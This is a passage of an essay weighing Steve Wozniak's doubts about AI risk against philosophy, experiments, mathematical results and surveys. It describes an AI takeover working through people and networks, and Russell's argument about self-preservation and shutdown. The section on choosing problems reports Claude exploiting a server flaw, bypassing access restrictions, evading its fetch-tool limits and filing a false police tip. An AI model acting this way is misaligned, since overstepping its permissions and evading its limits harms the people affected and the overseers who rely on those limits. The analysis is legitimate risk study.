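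Wozniak's fears in 2015 drew replies from both sides. Tegmark welcomed him to a growing group of technology pioneers who took the concerns seriously. Tim Oates, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), complained in TechCrunch's *Stop Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) about "yet another tech pioneer with no connection to artificial intelligence". Oates believed that machines could in theory become as skilful and flexible as people, according to UMBC's *Prof. Oates*, but he doubted that they would necessarily be dangerous. He wrote that a discontented superhuman AI might just as well "compose rap music in Latin".

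According to CircleBack, where he was chief scientist, Oates thought an AI would have to meet four conditions to cause a catastrophe. It would have to develop a sense of self, form radically new goals, choose a destructive plan out of a huge number of effective ones, and have resources on a global scale. Wozniak made a similar argument eighteen months later, and Russell's argument counts against both of them. The first two conditions are unnecessary if people supply the goal. On the third, Oates saw no reason why a destructive plan would be more likely than countless others, but Russell thought that a sufficiently capable system would try to preserve itself and acquire resources "to succeed in its assigned task", as AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* quotes him.

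Wozniak has a better defence if intuition is a skill, as some of his descriptions suggest. A machine that cannot work out what to do next or which approach might work will plan badly, which makes it much less dangerous. But his case then depends on what machines can do, not on whether they have feelings.

He is also right that a machine without aims of its own will not turn on people out of resentment. It is dangerous only through the aims that people give it or that it picks up in training, where a badly chosen reward can teach it an aim its trainers never wanted. Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave. If someone reaches for the off switch, such a machine can treat this as evidence that it is about to do something unwanted, which gives it a reason to allow the shutdown. People might then stay in control, as Wozniak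 expected, but only if somebody designs the machines that way.

### The steps to a takeover

Wozniak's practical objection was that machines could not complete all the steps to a takeover. Moore reported him saying in Orlando that every machine would have to communicate with every other. Lanier gives him some support, since he thinks the danger lies in the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world. He imagines cheap, 3D-printed drones that kill people, and argues that somebody has to control the drones whether terrorists or an AI sends them out.

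This is a good argument against a sudden takeover by machines alone. They would need electricity, spare parts and new chips. If they got rid of the people who provide these things, they would soon stop working unless they could already make and supply them without help.

But an AI could do harm through people, networks and existing industry without controlling every machine. It might need access to only a few important systems, and people connect systems because it is useful. It could also pay people to do physical work or trick them into it. The takeover of companies that Wozniak feared in March 2015 would not require an army of robots. Russell describes a similarly gradual danger, in which people grow feeble as machines take over managing civilisation. He takes this from E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*.

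Russell also worries that someone might deliberately release a badly designed system, and he points to the world's poor record against malware. By 2023 Wozniak himself was warning that "horrible people" would use AI to do "evil things" (Pringle, 2023, *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak isn't scared of A.I*). This warning is consistent with his doubts about a takeover, but not with the conclusion that people have nothing to fear from AI.

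### Would intelligent machines be partners?

Wozniak's last reason for not fearing AI was that truly intelligent machines would side with people. He had said in Austin that they would know they had to preserve nature, including humans. But under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A superintelligent machine could use that skill to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Bostrom allows some exceptions, since a very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal.

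Bostrom draws support from the philosopher David Hume, who thought that a belief cannot make anyone act without some desire. A machine might know that humans are part of nature and still have no desire to preserve humans or nature. Bostrom's thesis is only about what is possible, so it does not show that hostile machines are likely. But Wozniak had said that machines would be partners "just forever", and to support that he needed to show more than that they could be.

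Müller and Cannon (2021) object that the usual argument for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. A machine that escaped human control would presumably have general intelligence like that of people, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis is about the narrower skill of finding means to a goal. A machine clever enough to outwit humanity should also be able to see that counting sand is pointless. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If he is right, Wozniak's optimism has some basis.

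Dung replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a machine might be able to question its goal without having a motive to. If its only goal is to make paperclips, changing that goal would probably mean fewer paperclips. It could write excellent ethics papers and not care about ethics. People do change their goals, but Dung points out that they don't give up their drives for food and oxygen, which may be a closer comparison to the machine's goal.

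Dung also considers the argument that a superintelligence would be good if there are objective moral truths it could know and if judging an act to be right always motivates whoever makes the judgement to do it. In a 2020 survey of specialists in the foundations of ethics, about 65% accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths, and 41% accepted or leaned towards the link between judgement and motivation. Dung does not find the argument comforting, because he thinks the link is about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine said that killing was wrong and then killed everyone, philosophers who accept the link would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

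He leaves open whether a machine could learn the full range of complex real-world skills whatever reward it was given. If some skills can be learned only along with certain goals, intelligence does limit which goals a machine can have, but Wozniak would still have to show that those goals were friendly. Müller and Cannon, who reject the standard argument for existential risk, still think AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

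## What experiments, deployed systems and surveys show

Several of Wozniak's claims are factual, so evidence can test them separately from his overall argument. Most of the evidence is newer than his remarks, so it is a better test of his forecasts than of his judgment at the time.

### Dogs, toddlers and training data

Wozniak complained in Orlando that an AI needs thousands of pictures to recognise a dog and, unlike a one-year-old, still cannot tell a real dog from a poster of one. His figure was reasonable at the time. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that many researchers used to train image recognition, had over a million pictures in its standard set of 1,000 categories, about 120 of them dog breeds.

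But toddlers are less reliable than he suggested. In *Overextension in Early Language Development*, Rescorla (1980) examined records of the first 75 words of six children aged 12 to 20 months. The children applied about a third of the words too broadly, as when a toddler calls any four-legged animal a dog. They may still have seen the difference, since a child who has no word for a cow may use the closest word they know.

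One-year-olds are also still learning what pictures are. In *Grasping the Nature of Pictures*, DeLoache and colleagues (1998) showed babies realistic photographs of objects. Nine-month-olds rubbed the pictures and tried to pick the objects up off the page, whereas 19-month-olds mostly pointed at them. Wozniak's one-year-old falls between those ages. With the right sensor, a machine could already pass a version of his poster test. Face ID, which Apple released in 2017, projects infrared dots to measure the depth of a face, partly so that a photograph cannot unlock the phone. The test is harder for a system that sees only single flat images, which is probably the kind he had in mind.

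Machines had also learned from single examples by then, at least in the narrow task of recognizing handwritten characters, which are much simpler than dogs. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-Level Concept Learning Through Probabilistic Program Induction*, showed people and programs one example of an unfamiliar character and asked them to find the same character among 20. People got 4.5% wrong and the researchers' own program 3.3%, while an ordinary deep-learning network got 13.5% wrong. The researchers' program had a large advantage, because they had built in the idea that characters consist of pen strokes and had trained it on 30 other alphabets.

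*Grounded Language Acquisition Through the Eyes and Ears of a Single Child* (Vong and colleagues, 2024) came closer to Wozniak's comparison. It used about 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months, roughly 1% of his waking hours. A network learned to match frames from the video with the words people were saying at the time. Given a word and four frames from the child's video, it chose the right frame about 62% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Its accuracy was only about 35% on plain pictures of isolated objects. The study shows that a machine can learn some word meanings from a small part of one child's experience, but the child may have learned them differently, since the network had written transcripts and could go over the same recordings many times.

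Frank (2023), in *Bridging the Data Gap Between Children and Large Language Models*, estimated that language models receive 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as a child does. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, tries to close this gap by limiting entrants to 100 million words of training data, about as many as a child might hear by the early teens. In its first round, in 2023, the best small models did better on the organisers' tests than some models trained on trillions of words. The tests cover grammar and language comprehension, but not everything a teenager can do. The 2025 rules also limited models to ten passes over the data, because children don't hear everything repeated hundreds of times.

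Wozniak was right that children usually learn from much less data than machines do. But the comparison is hard to make fairly, because a child also has touch, movement and a brain shaped by evolution. A large trained model can often learn a new category from one or two examples, much as a child can after a year or more of looking at things. We also can't infer much about what a trained machine can do from how much data it needed.

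### Finding an approach

Mathematics is a good test of Wozniak's claim that machines cannot find an approach for themselves. Solving an old open problem usually takes an approach that nobody has yet found or made to work, and a computer can often check the result.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine described this as the first historically significant proof from an AI model and called the result innovative, though human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks.

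OpenAI released far more on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives is "NP-hard", meaning that almost certainly no fast algorithm can do it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), by her husband, prints the messages she sent him on the night of the release. She complained that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, but she also wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", and called it "alien craziness". She still thought that there might be a proof using a more natural code. People had not run out of ideas.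 Three computer scientists had rushed out a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof, as Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports.

Another of the October proofs concerns whether an algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole numbers, but the question about fractions stayed open because nobody could define the whole numbers among the fractions with a suitable kind of formula. Leech and colleagues explain that the model's 62-page proof does without the definition. The model also answered a question that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had asked in 2007, whether a quantum computer could carry out any operation efficiently with the help of a suitable classical oracle, a device that answers questions in a single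 step. Most specialists expected the answer to be no, but the model proved that it is yes.

These examples are hard to reconcile with Wozniak's claim if intuition means finding an approach that works. People gave the model little help. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from one prompt to one AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. By Leech and colleagues' count, only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, so the model was not simply searching for those.

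The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus doubted that anyone could draw wider conclusions. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the system might be a step towards human-level AI or just "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data in a verifiable domain". Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. He also objected that nobody knew the failure rate. A rough estimate is possible because OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI therefore had something to publish on about 9% of them, and Leech and colleagues report that the model fully solved 63% of those. The model failed on many problems, but human mathematicians had failed to solve them too.

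Marcus's point about generality is better supported. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more alarmed than Marcus, that the methods should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Yudkowsky worries that this includes AI research. Skill at testable tasks still leaves out much of what Wozniak meant by knowing what to do next, because in ordinary life nobody can definitively test a decision before making it.

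The most famous result was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude, and released it on 20 November. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checkers. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that it would fill more than 250,000 pages if written out.

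The human contribution here was considerable. In the letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two quite different methods from a simplified setting and guided the work to the right counterpart of that setting. Then "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", he wrote. His example, meant for specialists, starts from an older argument that proves a simpler relative of the hypothesis. That argument relies on a kind of repetition that is hard to find among the whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of "theta lifts", a tool of advanced number theory, and Claude proposed using √*X* steps for a sum of length *X*. Alpöge expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians.

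The Riemann proof is a greater achievement than the October results but weaker evidence against Wozniak, because a person with excellent intuition chose the direction and Claude supplied further ideas along the way.

### Choosing the problem

Wozniak's other complaint, that machines do not choose their own problems, has held up better. In 2026 OpenAI's model worked through the problems people had given it, and mathematicians had agreed for more than a century that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving.

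Research on AI-generated ideas gives him some support too. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), experts compared research proposals by people and by a language model without knowing which was which, and rated the model's as more novel. In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned proposal. When reviewers judged the finished projects, scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas, erasing the model's lead. The models are now old. People also set the broad topics in both studies, so neither tested whether an AI would pursue a question without being asked.

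But AI agents do choose smaller problems for themselves while they work on a task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude did things nobody intended. It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web-fetching tool. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", because Claude could not finish a task as given and worked around the obstacle when it should have stopped.

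In the oddest case, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026. It had instructions to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about one of them. The site marked the tip as spam, and the police did not learn of it until Anthropic told them in October. In a sense the machine made its own bad decision about what to do next, although only because people had told it to choose its own tasks.

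Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects. A list of incidents also doesn't show how often such cases occur, since it leaves out how many tasks Claude completed without trouble. Still, the cases weaken the comfort Wozniak took from his claim, because these agents were working on tasks people had given them and caused trouble through the intermediate steps.

### Thoughts and feelings

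No experiment can directly settle whether machines will have the "real thoughts and feelings" that Wozniak did not expect them to have in his lifetime. Language models learn from so much human writing about feelings that a model's claim to have them, or its denial, is very weak evidence.

Some researchers therefore look at how a system works instead of what it says. *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2025) lists features that are important in scientific theories of human consciousness. According to one theory, for example, a mind is conscious of information when a central "workspace" makes it available to many specialised processes at once. A system with more of these features is a better candidate for consciousness. In a 2023 report, many of the same researchers found no strong candidate among the AI systems they examined, but no obvious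 technical barrier to building one. *Initial Results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, combines several theories and perspectives into a probability estimate. It concludes that the evidence is against the language models of 2024 being conscious, though not decisively.

This approach assumes that the right kind of information processing could be enough for consciousness, which Searle denied with his Chinese room argument. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) also doubts it in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism*, arguing that consciousness probably depends on being alive. If he is right, a computer could have every feature on the list without being conscious.

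Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. The median respondent gave a 25% chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2034, when Wozniak would turn 84, and a 70% chance by 2100. Wozniak's expectation is therefore close to the middle of expert opinion, though most of these experts study machine learning rather than consciousness.

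### Surveys and forecasts

AI researchers expected machines to surpass people sooner than Wozniak did, who spoke of hundreds of years in both 2015 and 2017. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace and colleagues (2018) surveyed 352 researchers in 2016, the year of his reversal. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that within 45 years unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another group, asked when machines would be able to do every occupation fully, gave an answer of 122 years. The two questions are so similar that the gap probably comes mostly from their wording. Wozniak was talking about machines that could do everything and run the world, so the longer forecast may be the fairer comparison, and by that measure he was less of an outlier than the shorter one suggests.

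Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the survey, the 50% date for every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce human-level AI. That agrees with Wozniak's remark that Moore's law would not be enough, but it does not support his timescale, because researchers may find new methods.

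Two of DeepMind's founders, who signed the January 2015 open letter along with Wozniak, now expect human-level AI very soon. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis put it two to three years away and said "I'm updating nearer and nearer". In November, according to Digg, Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, meaning a machine that can do the mental work people can typically do. That is a lower standard than Hassabis's, which is the full range of human abilities. Both men know unreleased systems well, but they also help to run a company that benefits when people believe AGI is near.

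Such forecasts can be far off, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed. Researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a famous open problem of that kind. Mowshowitz reports that a week before the proof, the forecast on the site Metaculus was still about 2035, though he notes that many forecasters there do not keep their numbers up to date. Claude itself had put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

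Forecasters have also expected AI to advance faster than it did. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Wozniak himself expected self-driving cars and later gave up on them. Surveys are a useful record of what informed people believe, and the changes between rounds show that AI has improved faster than those people expected. But surveys are a poor basis for certainty about any date. That uncertainty matters more to Wozniak's position than the actual date does, because he could feel calm about a distant danger only if he had good reason to think it was distant.
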